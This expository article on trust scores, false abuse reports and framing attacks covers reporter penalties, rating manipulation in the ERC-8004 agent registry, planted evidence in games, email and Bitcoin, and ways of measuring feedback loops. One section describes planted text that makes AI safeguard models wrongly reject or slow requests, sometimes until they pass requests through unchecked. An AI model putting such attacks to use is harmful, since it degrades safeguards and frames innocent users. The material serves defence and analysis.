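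Across 12 settings, EscRepVote came first in four, second in seven and third in one. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it for an operator that doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. It lowers a reporter's influence after a false report but never removes the reporter, so it penalizes honest mistakes much less than Backfire does. It also needed less computation for verification than Checked in eight of the settings, but 71 percent more in the worst one.

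Small differences between the mechanisms mean little. When the researchers retested EscRepVote with the same settings but only four runs, its score in the first column of the table was 3.40 instead of 2.76. There is good evidence that reporter scores beat the naive rule and that Backfire is risky, but it doesn't establish the best penalty size. Tripling the penalty for false reports did best in six of nine comparisons, and the other three had no clear pattern.

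The ground truth in these experiments also came from an AI model, which judged whether each agent had broken a rule. A more expensive AI judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 percent of agents, but the first judge had cleared 20 to 24 percent of the agents that the second considered violators. Comparing two AI judges can't reveal mistakes that both make.

The bad agents also did not attack the verifier. The verifier reads the reporter's stated reason, so a false reporter could write one that misleads it. An operator can reduce this risk by having the verifier judge the conduct before it receives the accusation, or by using the accusation only to find the relevant part of the record. Neither precaution helps if an attacker has planted misleading signals in the record itself.

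### Throwaway accounts

A reporter score works only if reporters keep the same identity. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, no agent could leave and come back under a new name. On a real platform, a rival could open 50 accounts and file one false report from each. Because a newcomer's score of 2/3 equals the threshold, each report would trigger a check. The penalties would never escalate, since no account would file a second report.

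Each check is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. If it wrongly upholds 2 percent of false reports, and its errors are independent, 50 reports have a 64 percent chance of getting an innocent agent removed. The real risk is probably lower, because a verifier that reads the same record twice will usually give the same answer. An operator can lower it further by storing each verdict and rechecking cleared conduct only when a report contains new evidence.

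Giving newcomers a lower starting score to limit false reports hurts honest newcomers more than attackers. If new accounts started at 0.2, four of them would have to report someone before the total reached 2/3. An attacker could easily manage that with a script, but a newcomer who was the only witness to an offence could not reach the total alone.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this dilemma is hard to escape. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

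If names were permanent, players could punish cheats by cheating them in the next round, and everyone would have reason to cooperate. When players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. One solution is for established players to cheat newcomers for a while. Cheating then gains a player 1 point, but returning under a new name leaves the player 2 points worse off in the next round, because they lose 1 instead of gaining 1. This deters cheating, but it also penalizes honest newcomers.

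Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players and a few of them are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than one that distrusts newcomers. This distrust therefore results from free identities, and better scoring can't remove it. They discuss charging an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but keeps out people who can't afford it or would gain little from joining. They also discuss a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym for each community without revealing who they are. Someone who lost their good reputation under that pseudonym couldn't start again there.

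### Ratings in the ERC-8004 agent registry

ERC-8004 is a public registry where AI agents list themselves and receive ratings that other agents can check before doing business with them. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a small fee. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registry on three blockchains (Ethereum, BSC and Base) from its launch in January 2026 until mid-May. By then it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings.

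The registry stops an agent's owner from rating that agent, but the owner can get around this by using a new address. The registry also doesn't require reviewers to show that they have used the agent. The researchers set the threshold for trust at an average score of 90 out of 100, and the median agent on each blockchain needed one extra top rating to reach it. The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base.

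It is just as cheap to ruin a competitor's score. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts enormous numbers, including negative ones. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target score of t, an attacker submits one rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

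Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent such extremes, but it wouldn't protect most agents. An agent with eight perfect ratings would fall to 88.9, below the threshold, after a single zero. Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median or a trimmed average, which works well for agents with many ratings. But rated agents on Base had only 4.3 ratings on average. If an agent has four ratings of 100, four zeros from new addresses would lower its median to 50, and submitting them would cost about one cent in total.

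According to the specification, fake identities can distort unfiltered averages. Users are expected to choose whose ratings to count, and other systems are expected to emerge that rate the reviewers. The researchers found no such systems yet. They flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same address, which included 74 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 percent on BSC and 91 percent on Base. Shared funding is indirect evidence of coordination, since a currency exchange may also send money to many unrelated customers. But the flagged groups often moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like software than independent opinion.

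These findings show that attacking a rival would be cheap, but they don't show that such attacks are common. The researchers thought the largest groups were probably generating reputations automatically, and they didn't measure whether anyone lost money as a result. The sums at stake were also small. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, though that was still 259 times the cost of an attack.

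To make attacks more expensive, Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a completed task. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of either. The researchers also want to cap the influence of each funding source and make a score cost more to influence when more money depends on it. Tying ratings to transactions would suit a marketplace, although a rival could still buy the cheapest service to gain the right to complain. It suits abuse reports much less well, because the victim of a phishing email has never bought anything from the sender.

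Operators can handle abuse reports from new accounts according to the harm alleged. A new account's report of spam can wait until an established account confirms it or a reviewer has time. Operators should check a report of an attack in progress immediately, no matter who sent it, since the check itself does not harm the accused.

### Keeping honest people willing to report

Penalties for false reports can silence honest witnesses while barely affecting attackers. Suppose a user values stopping an abuser at 5 points and keeping their own account at 100. Under a rule like Backfire, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of rejection is below 4.8 percent. A witness who thinks the verifier has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the report will stay silent. An attacker with a throwaway account has nothing to lose and will report anyway.

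Ye and Steinhardt's experiments can't show how strong this effect would be, because their agents received no direct feedback on whether the verifier had upheld their reports, and the standard instructions mentioned only that the accused might be banned. Reporter scores therefore helped mostly by filtering out bad reports, not by changing what agents chose to report. People who know about the penalty may behave quite differently. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because users feared getting it in return. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't tell the accused who reported them.

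Because EscRepVote's penalties keep growing and never expire, it also eventually ignores anyone who is occasionally wrong, though 15 rounds are too short to show this. An honest reporter who is wrong 5 percent of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. Under RepVote, the score would stay near 0.95. The most active honest reporters, such as volunteer moderators and people who suffer constant harassment, would lose their influence first.

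The verifier's mistakes make this worse. If it rejects one in five valid reports, a reporter who is always right will have about two rejections after ten reports, and a score of 0.50. The operator can help by lowering the score only for reports that the check disproved, not for those it couldn't settle. The operator can also count only the last 100 reports. The reporter with a 5 percent error rate would then stay at about 0.68, while an abuser trying to stay above the threshold could file no more than five false reports per hundred.

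European law is milder than either Backfire or EscRepVote. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act treats people who misuse the reporting system much like those who repeatedly post illegal content. In the text reproduced by Prighter, online platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. They must assess each case individually. An honest reporter who is sometimes wrong should be safe, because the rule applies only when errors are both frequent and obvious.

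The same conditions make the rule easy to evade. A campaign that uses each account once has no frequent reporters, and a plausible lie isn't manifestly unfounded. When the law was still a draft, Kayser-Bril doubted it would change much, because a report would count as valid if its author declared it was made in good faith. Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the draft gave platforms little reason to stop removing content before checking the reports.

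Operators can't protect the accused only by identifying bad reporters. Kayser-Bril found that Facebook told people nothing when someone reported them, and that victims considered the appeals process illusory. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed online creators who had been mass-reported and found that the attacks left them with few ways to get help. An operator should tell the accused what the allegation is and let them answer before imposing a lasting penalty. If the danger is too urgent for that, the operator can use a temporary hold, provided its own check supports the accusation.

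The operator should keep the reporter score separate from the trust score that controls access, because a good customer may file careless reports and a company with an excellent record may lie about a competitor. As with blocked accounts, the operator should also check a small random share of the reports it would otherwise ignore, so that a reporter with a low score has a chance to recover.

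## Guarding against planted evidence

An attacker can get an innocent account penalised without accusing it of anything. If a detector looks for a certain signal, the attacker can plant that signal in the victim's record. The detector detects the signal correctly, but the operator blames the wrong party. Reporter scores don't help, because nobody has filed a report.

Ricochet, the anti-cheat program for the shooting game Call of Duty, has banned hundreds of thousands of accounts. PC Gamer's *Activision says it fixed a workaround in Call of Duty anti-cheat* reports that the game's publisher admitted a "workaround" had affected a small number of legitimate accounts, and restored them. Hitmarker's *Activision patches anti-cheat workaround used to ban innocent Call of Duty players* gives the explanation published by the maker of a cheating program, which is that Ricochet searched the memory of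 players' computers for text associated with cheats, and anyone could plant that text by sending it to a player in a message.

The cheat maker claimed that the trick could have banned anyone, while Activision said it affected a small number of players. Both have an interest in how serious the trick appears, so its scale is unclear.

### Who could have caused the signal?

Before counting a signal towards a trust score, the operator should ask who can cause it, how difficult or expensive that would be, and whether the system can identify who caused it.

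| Signal in the account's record | Who else can cause it | Cost to them | Can the system tell who did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command signed with the account's secret key | Someone who has stolen the key | High | Not from the signature alone |
| A network message with the account's address but no signature | Someone who can forge or share the address | Low to moderate | No |
| Newsletters sent to people who never asked for them | Anyone who can fill in the sign-up form | Very low | The sender may have records of the sign-up, but the recipient's mail provider doesn't |
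| Fake clicks on adverts on the account's website | Anyone with a network of bots | Low | Sometimes, from the source of the traffic |
| Payments with stolen cards at the account's shop | Anyone with stolen card numbers | Low | Partly, since the shop could be involved |
| Fake praise for the account's products | Anyone willing to buy reviews | Low | Rarely, since the seller could have bought them too |
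| Suspicious text in an AI agent's input | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Almost nothing | Yes, if the system records where each text came from |

If a stranger can cheaply cause a signal and the system can't tell who did, that signal shouldn't lower a trust score by itself.

Planted evidence can distort rates too. Card testers try stolen card numbers in online shops to see which still work. Suppose a shop takes 2,000 payments a month and cardholders dispute 10 of them, or 0.5 percent. If a card tester then makes 50 purchases and the cardholders dispute them all, the rate rises to 2.9 percent. A payment company that suspends shops above 1 percent would suspend this one, whether the tester picked it at random or was working for a rival.

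Even rare planting makes repeated flags much weaker evidence. In the 10,000-account example, three independent flags in three weeks put the chance of abuse above 99 percent. Suppose attackers frame 10 of the 9,900 honest accounts by triggering a flag on each every week. After three weeks, about 22 abusive accounts and 10 framed ones have three flags, so the chance of abuse falls to 68 percent.

After ten weeks, all 10 framed accounts have ten flags in a row. On average, fewer than one abusive account does, because the detector flags each of them in only 60 percent of weeks. In this example, an unbroken run of flags is more likely to mean framing than abuse. Real abusers vary more, and some would be flagged every week, so a perfect run doesn't prove innocence, but it does give an operator good reason to check where the signals came from.

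### Subscription bombing

The largest well-documented case wasn't aimed at the accounts that received the penalty. *Subscription Bombing* (2016), by Spamhaus, which runs several widely used email blocklists, describes an attack over the weekend of 13 and 14 August 2016. Attackers used bots to sign up more than 100 government email addresses to mailing lists, at over 1,000 requests a minute. The lists' confirmations and newsletters flooded the mailboxes and made them useless for a considerable time.

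A newsletter that nobody requested looks like spam to a mail provider. Spamhaus began to blocklist the internet addresses that sent the most mail of this kind. It wrote that it was reluctant to do so but considered it necessary to limit the damage.

Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus* reproduces the notice that came with the listings, which covered tens of networks. Spamhaus told each newsletter service that it was failing to verify new subscribers. To have its listing removed, a service had to clean up its mailing list. Spamhaus also told it to add a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) and confirmed opt-in (sending no newsletters until the subscriber clicks a link in a confirmation email).

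That diagnosis was wrong for many of the senders. Spamhaus later acknowledged that many of the abused lists already used confirmed opt-in, which helped little because the confirmation emails alone could flood a mailbox. At one company, attackers signed up nine addresses more than 9,000 times each in two weeks, so the company sent each address about 640 confirmation emails a day. About half of the attacks used account sign-ups at WordPress sites instead of mailing lists, so securing newsletters alone would not have stopped them.

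The senders hadn't meant any harm, but only they could secure their forms, so some pressure on them was defensible. The pressure was also milder than it sounds, because many and perhaps most of the listings weren't blocking mail, according to Word to the Wise, which relied partly on information from industry contacts. The listings worked more like warnings, and Spamhaus found that most email companies cleaned up quickly.

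These attacks are now cheap and routine. Payer and Wüest (2026), in *Subscription Bombing*, analysed 24 campaigns from late 2024 totalling 46,970 unwanted emails, an average of 1,957 per campaign. One service charged as little as $1 per 1,000 emails. Its order numbers rose by 17,323 in 767 hours, which suggests about 23 campaigns an hour.

Payer and Wüest list the usual motives as harassment, hiding another attack, preparing the victim for a fake technical support call, and overloading an organisation's email. None of these motives is to harm the newsletter senders, so any penalty on them is a by-product. They still risk being blocklisted, for example when victims report the newsletters.

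Better authentication wouldn't protect against attackers who sign other people up for newsletters. In two such attacks on managers at one company, 92 percent of the emails passed SPF, which checks whether a server has permission to send mail for its domain. The newsletter services really had sent the emails, and SPF can't show who requested them.

### Bitcoin's misbehaviour score

In other attacks, the attacker wants the penalty to be applied. Each computer, or node, in the Bitcoin network exchanges data with other nodes, its peers, and used to keep a misbehaviour score for each one. Under the original rules, bad messages added points, and at 100 points the node banned the peer's internet address for 24 hours.

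Biryukov and Pustogarov (2014), in *Bitcoin over Tor isn't a good idea*, showed how an attacker could use these bans against people who connected through Tor. Tor is a network that hides its users' addresses by sending their traffic out through shared computers called exits. The attacker could make Bitcoin nodes ban any exits she chose, although the exits' operators had done nothing wrong. If she got all the exits banned except her own, Tor users could reach Bitcoin only through exits or Bitcoin nodes she controlled. She could then delay their transactions or hide some transactions from them.

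Biryukov and Pustogarov estimated that this would cost less than $2,500 a month, and tested the plan by tracking their own clients on the real networks. The bans were only a step towards controlling the traffic, but the plan depended on nodes penalising the wrong party.

Fan, Wuthier and colleagues described a more direct attack, which they called defamation, in *The Security Investigation of Ban Score and Misbehavior Tracking in Bitcoin Network* (2022). The attacker sends bad messages in an innocent peer's name, and the node bans that peer. When each message added only one point, reaching 100 points took a tenth of a second on average. To interfere with an existing connection, the attacker must be able to watch it, for instance from the same wireless network. Zou, Fan and Ma tested similar "slander" attacks on real nodes in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Bitcoin's Misbehavior-Score Mechanism*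 (2024).

Fan and colleagues describe a complete 24-hour ban, but Bitcoin's developers had already softened automatic bans by then and renamed the penalty "discouragement", so the victims probably lost less than this description suggests. The developer sipa (2020) explained in *Replace automatic bans with discouragement filter* that nodes still accepted connections from misbehaving addresses but dropped those connections first when short of room. Nodes also avoided initiating connections to those addresses.

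When Fan and colleagues reported the attack in 2021, the developers agreed that the score did little against such attackers. They removed some of the rules but kept the score because it deterred some other misbehaviour.

The developers abolished the running score in June 2024, for reasons unrelated to defamation. In *net_processing*, sipa (2024) argued that it was arbitrary to tolerate some violations four or nine times and others never, and that an attacker could easily stay just below the limit. Any violation that still counts now leads to immediate discouragement, so for some violations a forger needs only one message instead of five or ten. This makes framing slightly easier, but the penalty is mild enough that the change matters much less than it would have under the old bans.

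The developers have continued to question the remaining penalties. In July 2025, *net, validation* (ajtowns, 2025) proposed that nodes stop discouraging peers for invalid transactions, because the rule gave no protection against deliberate attackers.

### Extortion through fake ad clicks

An attacker may profit just by threatening to trigger a penalty. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, described an email to someone whose websites earned money from Google's AdSense adverts. The senders demanded $5,000 in bitcoin and threatened otherwise to flood the sites with bots that clicked on the adverts, so that Google's fraud detection would suspend the account. They claimed that a suspension usually lasted a month and a second could be permanent.

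The owner thought the threat was probably empty but had seen a substantial rise in invalid traffic over the previous month. Google declined to discuss the case, but it called such sabotage "extremely rare in practice" and said its systems look for it and take it into account. Google also offers victims a form for reporting sabotage, and it filters out most invalid traffic before advertisers or site owners feel any effect. The case shows that criminals see value in the threat, but it doesn't show that the attack works, because Google gave no figures and KrebsOnSecurity didn't report a suspension.

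The value of such a threat depends on the penalty. If a site earns $6,000 a month and its owner expects a month's suspension, paying $5,000 can look cheaper. If Google only cancels the fake clicks, the attack costs the owner almost nothing, so the owner has little reason to pay. A rule that punishes a second offence more harshly makes the next threat more valuable, because after one suspension, another attack is more likely to get the site suspended permanently.

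### Planted text and AI safeguards

Many companies place a safeguard model in front of an AI system to reject dangerous requests. An attacker can make the safeguard reject a legitimate request by inserting text into it. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that about 30 characters of innocent-looking text could make Llama Guard 3, a safeguard model from Meta, reject more than 97 percent of legitimate requests. The attacker needed full access to the safeguard model, which is public, and some way to alter the victim's requests, such as a compromised template.

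*From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that planted text in material fetched by an AI agent made safeguards use 13 to 63 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In complete systems, responses took up to 148 times as long. One poisoned document could also slow down other agents that shared the safeguard. When they ran out of resources, some safeguards let requests through unchecked.

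Both papers deal with blocked or delayed requests, and a trust score could prolong the damage. If each rejection counts as a flag, one altered template could use up a user's whole allowance of flags in a morning, and the user would stay restricted even after removing the planted text. Delays can do similar harm if a monitor counts timeouts as failures by the agent.

An operator can guard against much planted evidence by recording the source of every piece of text. If a hostile phrase arrives in a support ticket, the system should flag the ticket and its sender. The agent's record should change only if the agent acts on the phrase.

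Even then, the agent differs from a user who breaks the rules on purpose. An agent that obeys hostile text is dangerous even if no one is to blame, so the operator should keep it away from untrusted text or sensitive tools until its developer fixes the weakness. A general loss of trust would also restrict it on tasks where it reads no outside text.

### Comparing the defences

Counting only authenticated acts works best against forgery. If every Bitcoin message had carried proof of its sender, nobody could have defamed a peer by imitating it. Fan and colleagues noted that Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, authenticates connections between nodes, but they feared the extra load on Bitcoin, where they estimated that about a million connections would need encryption. Authentication wouldn't have helped the Tor exits, which did relay the bad messages, or the banned Call of Duty players, whose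 computers did contain the suspicious text.

In those cases, the operator needs to separate what an account did from what others did to it. An anti-cheat program can ignore text that arrived as a message and look for a running cheat. A blocklist operator can judge a newsletter service by whether it secures its forms and stops emailing people who never confirm, since the service controls both. This is harder with faked route instability, because a distant router can detect the changes but not who caused them.

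Requiring confirmation means waiting for a second kind of evidence that the same attacker couldn't easily create. Planted clicks don't confirm one another, and neither do coordinated reports. The operator doesn't need such confirmation for every flag. Suppose the rule blocks an account after three flags in 12 weeks, and half of all flags, true or false, are "own-act" flags, which come from acts that only the account itself could have performed. Suppose also that each framed account receives a planted flag every week.

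| Flags needed within 12 weeks | Abusive accounts blocked | Framed accounts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any three | 99.7% | 100% |
| Three, including at least one own-act flag | 98.4% | 11% |
| Three, including at least two own-act flags | 91% | 0.6% |
| Three own-act flags | 75% | 0.02% |

In the second row, a framed account is blocked only if the detector also wrongly flags something the account itself did. The chance of that is 1 percent each week, or 11 percent over 12 weeks. Requiring one own-act flag therefore protects nearly nine in ten framed accounts and lets only about 1 percent more of the abusive ones escape. Requiring three protects almost all framed accounts but misses a quarter of the abusive ones. The best choice depends on how many abusers leave evidence in their own accounts' actions. If most of them work only through other people's accounts, even requiring one own-act flag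 would miss many.

Discounting signals that are cheap to plant is simpler, because the operator only has to change the signals' weights. A signal's weight should fall as planting it gets cheaper and the penalty gets more damaging. A signal that costs $1 to plant can reasonably send a message to a spam folder, but it shouldn't close a business. Cheap signals are still useful for choosing what to inspect, as long as the operator inspects the suspicious event rather than watching the whole account more closely. Otherwise, an attacker could use planted signals to start the loop in which more inspection produces more false flags.

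Fan and colleagues also considered replacing the misbehaviour score with a good-behaviour score. A peer would gain a point for each valid block (a batch of Bitcoin transactions) it passed on and lose none for bad messages. An attacker who imitated a peer could then raise that peer's score but never lower it. *DyPBP* (2025) describes a similar system that rewards peers for passing on unique blocks and transaction fees. This approach protects established peers well, but it can't distinguish an attacker from an honest newcomer, since both start without points.

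Reducing the consequences is the only one of these defences that doesn't require the operator to know who caused the signal. Bitcoin did this when it replaced bans with discouragement. Sipa suggested going further by measuring how much computing power and bandwidth each peer uses and slowing down the heaviest users whenever resources run short. Someone who forged traffic in a peer's name could still get that peer slowed down, but only until soon after the forgery stopped. This approach suits misconduct that mainly wastes resources, but data theft still calls for a temporary hold.

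### When offenders claim to have been framed

If operators accept that evidence can be planted, real offenders will say that someone planted the evidence against them. Anyone can easily make this claim, so the operator should treat it as a reason to check, but not as proof.

In the earlier example, 22 abusive accounts and 10 framed ones had three flags after three weeks. If all 32 claim to be victims, about a third of the claims are true, but the operator can't tell which ones from the claims alone. It has to check its own records of where each signal came from. If this check clears 80 percent of the framed accounts and mistakenly clears 5 percent of the abusive ones, it would free 8 victims and about 1 offender. The victims usually can't do this check, because only the operator has the records.

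Some offenders will plant evidence against themselves as cover. A website owner who pays for fake clicks could add a burst of obvious bot traffic and blame a rival. The extra traffic makes sabotage look more plausible, but it doesn't erase evidence against the owner, such as a payment to the click supplier. And if the operator cancels the income from every fake click, the owner makes no money from them even if the operator believes the story.

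Dismissing every claim can also harm players who were wrongly banned. Hitmarker describes a wave of Call of Duty bans that hit several well-known players, and many others assumed they were cheating. Some of them, including two former professionals, later got their accounts back, but their reputations had already suffered, and one demanded an apology from Activision. Players without an audience would have found it harder to get their bans reviewed.

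A warning sent before the flags arrive deserves more attention than an excuse made afterwards. The website owner who received the AdSense threat could have forwarded it to Google before any flood of clicks began. But an offender can send himself a threatening email, so an early warning should lead the operator to examine the source of the traffic that follows, not to ignore what the detector finds.

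## Testing the system and reversing wrong penalties

Many of the settings described so far depend on numbers that each operator has to measure for itself, such as loop gain and the cost of framing someone. Operators can estimate some of these numbers before launch, but others only afterwards.

### Replay and simulation before launch

The operator can start by running the detector, the score and the gate in shadow mode, which some routers support, over several months of logged events. People then check a random sample of the accounts that the system would have restricted.

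With the detector from earlier sections, about 15 of the 9,900 honest accounts should reach the penalty threshold of three flags in 12 weeks if errors are independent. Suppose the replay finds 60. The detector is probably repeating the same mistake about the same accounts, as it did with the company that ran a backup script every Sunday. The new penalties can't have caused the excess, because none of them took effect. Once the operator has fixed these repeated mistakes, the replay count becomes a baseline. If the system restricts many more honest accounts than that after launch, the likely cause is a feedback loop or an attack.

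A simulation includes the reactions that a replay leaves out. The operator writes scripts that simulate several kinds of account, including the retrying client described earlier and a security specialist. Other scripts simulate attackers who plant signals, file false reports from new accounts, or stay just below the threshold. People who didn't design the system should write the attackers' scripts, because designers tend to test the attacks they have already prevented.

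Nobody knows before launch how strongly real users will react to penalties, so the operator should test a range of values. If about the same number of honest accounts are blocked whether a penalty causes 0 or 0.6 extra flags, the exact value hardly matters. If the number rises steeply within that range, users' reaction should be the first thing the operator measures after launch.

### What it costs to get an honest account blocked

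The operator should also work out the cheapest way to get an innocent account blocked. If planting one flag costs $5, an attacker can block a rival for $15 under the three-flag rule. If each flag also doubles the weekly risk of another, the attacker can plant fewer and rely on the detector's mistaken flags to reach three.

| Flags planted | Chance of a block within 12 weeks, no loop | Chance if each flag doubles the risk |
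|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 12% |
| Two | 18% | 57% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

The attack costs more if the system requires at least one flag from an act that only the account itself could have performed. The operator should plan for an attacker who plants two flags and then waits for the detector to make a mistake. This costs $10 for roughly a 10 percent chance of success, or about $105 per blocked account. An operator who assumes that the attacker plants a flag every week for 12 weeks would overestimate the cost, because that attack costs $60 for an 11 percent chance, or about $530 per blocked account.

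If a rival gains $1,000 of business from each suspension, spending $105 to cause one is still profitable. The operator could make planting even harder, or replace the suspension with a brief slowdown, so that a successful attack earns less than it costs.

### Measuring loop gain by withholding penalties

Comparing penalised accounts with all the others is a misleading way to measure the effect of penalties. In the 10,000-account example, the detector flags 60 abusive accounts and 198 honest ones in the first week. Even if penalties have no effect, it will flag 15.5 percent of these 258 accounts the next week, compared with 2.2 percent of the rest. Penalties appear to make a flag about seven times as likely, but the difference arises entirely because the flagged group contains a larger share of abusers.

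Comparing the same accounts before and after the penalty can mislead in the other direction. The penalties again did nothing, but all 258 accounts were flagged in the first week and only about 40 in the second, which looks like powerful deterrence.

Random withholding avoids both mistakes:

1. When a flag would bring a lasting penalty, the operator still blocks the harmful request, but a random draw decides whether the penalty takes effect.
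2. The operator handles every later flag in the usual way in both groups.
3. After eight weeks or more, it compares the average number of later penalties per account.

The difference, D, includes the penalties that the first one caused, the penalties those caused, and so on. It therefore equals g + g² + g³ + …, or g/(1 − g), where g is the loop gain. Solving for g gives

g = D/(1 + D).

Suppose 1,000 accounts receive the first penalty and then a total of 1,900 later penalties, while 1,000 accounts that do not receive it get a total of 1,600. D is 0.3, so g is about 0.23. If the number of later penalties has a standard deviation of 2 per account, the 95 percent margin on D is about 0.18, and g could be from 0.11 to 0.32. Testing four times as many accounts would halve the margin on D.

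Withholding penalties measures what a penalty leads to, whether or not the account deserved it, whereas randomly releasing blocked cases measures how many blocks were wrong. People should check a sample of the extra penalties, since some may be deserved. The operator should also calculate the gain, g, separately for groups such as security specialists, for whom it may be far above average. If D is negative, the misconduct the penalties deter outweighs the further flags they generate.

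### Adding small random changes to the score

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a test that an operator can use without knowing which routes a loop might take. The operator adds a small random number to each score before the system uses it, then checks whether later scores move with that number. The random number has no connection to the account's conduct, so it can affect later scores only through feedback. A correlation between today's and tomorrow's scores wouldn't be evidence of a loop, because the two are nearly always correlated even without one.

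If raising today's score by 10 points raises tomorrow's by 3 on average, the feedback slope is 0.3. With n accounts, the standard error of the slope is about

(ordinary variation in scores)/(size of the added noise × √n),

with both variations measured as standard deviations. For 10,000 accounts, ordinary variation of 5 points and added noise of 1 point, the standard error is 0.05. That is enough to detect a slope of 0.3 but not one of 0.05. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the trade-off, which is that more noise measures feedback better but makes the live scores worse.

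Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier. They added artificial feedback to the records, using rules that broke one of the method's assumptions, and the method still recovered the feedback's general shape. This shows that the method can find a known loop, but not how common such loops are in live systems.

A trust score is a running total, so noise added to the stored total would still be there the next day and would look like feedback. The operator should add noise only to the copy that the gate and the detector use. The operator can also restrict the noise to the lenient direction, so that nobody loses access because of the experiment.

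### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Randomly withholding enforcement is sometimes unacceptable because it would leave harmful material online and malicious users could exploit the randomness. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng, who worked at Meta, and Robert West, used Facebook's existing thresholds instead.

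A classifier gave each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to view all comments. Above a higher one, it deleted the comment and warned its writer. The researchers compared what happened after comments that scored just below and just above each threshold, looking for a sudden difference, as in the earlier comparison of accounts near a gate.

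The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American users from June to August 2022. For each user, and separately for each thread, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments closer to the threshold. They then counted later comments and how many of them Facebook hid or deleted.

Facebook deleted some comments that scored below the threshold after users reported them, while other systems prevented the deletion of some that scored above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 20 to 70 percent at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, the effect of a deletion is 0.06/0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

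| Whose later comments | Change in comments hidden or deleted | Change in comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 |
| First-time offenders, next 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Repeat offenders, next 28 days | −0.28 | −9.8 (not significant) |
| Everyone in threads of up to 20 comments | −0.95 | −13.2 |
| Everyone in longer threads | +2.3 (not significant) | +43 (not significant) |

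Among first-time offenders, deleting a comment cut violations in the following week by about half and comments by about a third, compared with averages of 0.23 violations and 13 comments for those just below the deletion threshold. The number of comments then recovered, but the drop in violations lasted. Facebook also suspended repeat offenders for a day, and the researchers left that day out of the count. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later behaviour.

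On average, a deletion with a warning led to fewer later penalties, the opposite of a self-reinforcing loop. The study counted only violations that Facebook caught, so part of the fall may have come from users who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed. Such evasion can't easily explain why violations also fell among other people in the short threads, who received no warning and saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything.

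The results apply only to comments near Facebook's thresholds. They also don't show how people reacted to a wrongful deletion, and an honest user who receives an unfair warning may behave differently from someone who made a threat.

Before comparing accounts just on either side of its gate, an operator should check whether accounts cluster unusually on the safe side. If abusers know the threshold and stop just short of it, the two groups are no longer alike.

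### Warning signs

Experiments take weeks, so the operator also needs figures that it can check every day.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A growing share of penalties falls on a few accounts | Those accounts are offending more | Their flag rate in a uniform random sample of requests |
| An account draws repeated flags without new conduct | Several monitors logged the same event | Whether the flags share a request, a file or a text |
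| One account receives a burst of reports | It really did something offensive in public | The conduct itself, and whether the reporters are new or act together |

Some concentration of flags is normal. In the 10,000-account example, the 1 percent of accounts that are abusive should draw about 23 percent of flags. If the most-flagged 1 percent draw 40 percent one month, but evidence from outside the detector, such as victims' complaints, hasn't increased, the operator should look for a feedback loop.

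An alarm for bursts of reports also needs a sensible threshold. If a typical account receives two independent reports a week, it will receive ten or more by chance in about one week in 21,500. With 10,000 accounts, an alarm set at ten would go off by chance about once every two weeks, which is rare enough for people to investigate every case.

### How often appeals succeed

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can challenge a platform's decision through the platform's own complaint system and then take the dispute to a certified outside body. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* reported that platforms had reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users had appealed internally.

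*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed 39.1 percent of 45.3 million decisions, in full or in part. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent, YouTube 9.6 percent, and the online shop SHEIN 93.5 percent.

Outside bodies decided only 7,770 disputes in those six months, and 85.5 percent went against the platform. That figure probably includes many rulings made by default, so it doesn't show that the platforms were wrong that often. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest such bodies, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send the disputed content. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 72 percent of its decisions were defaults.

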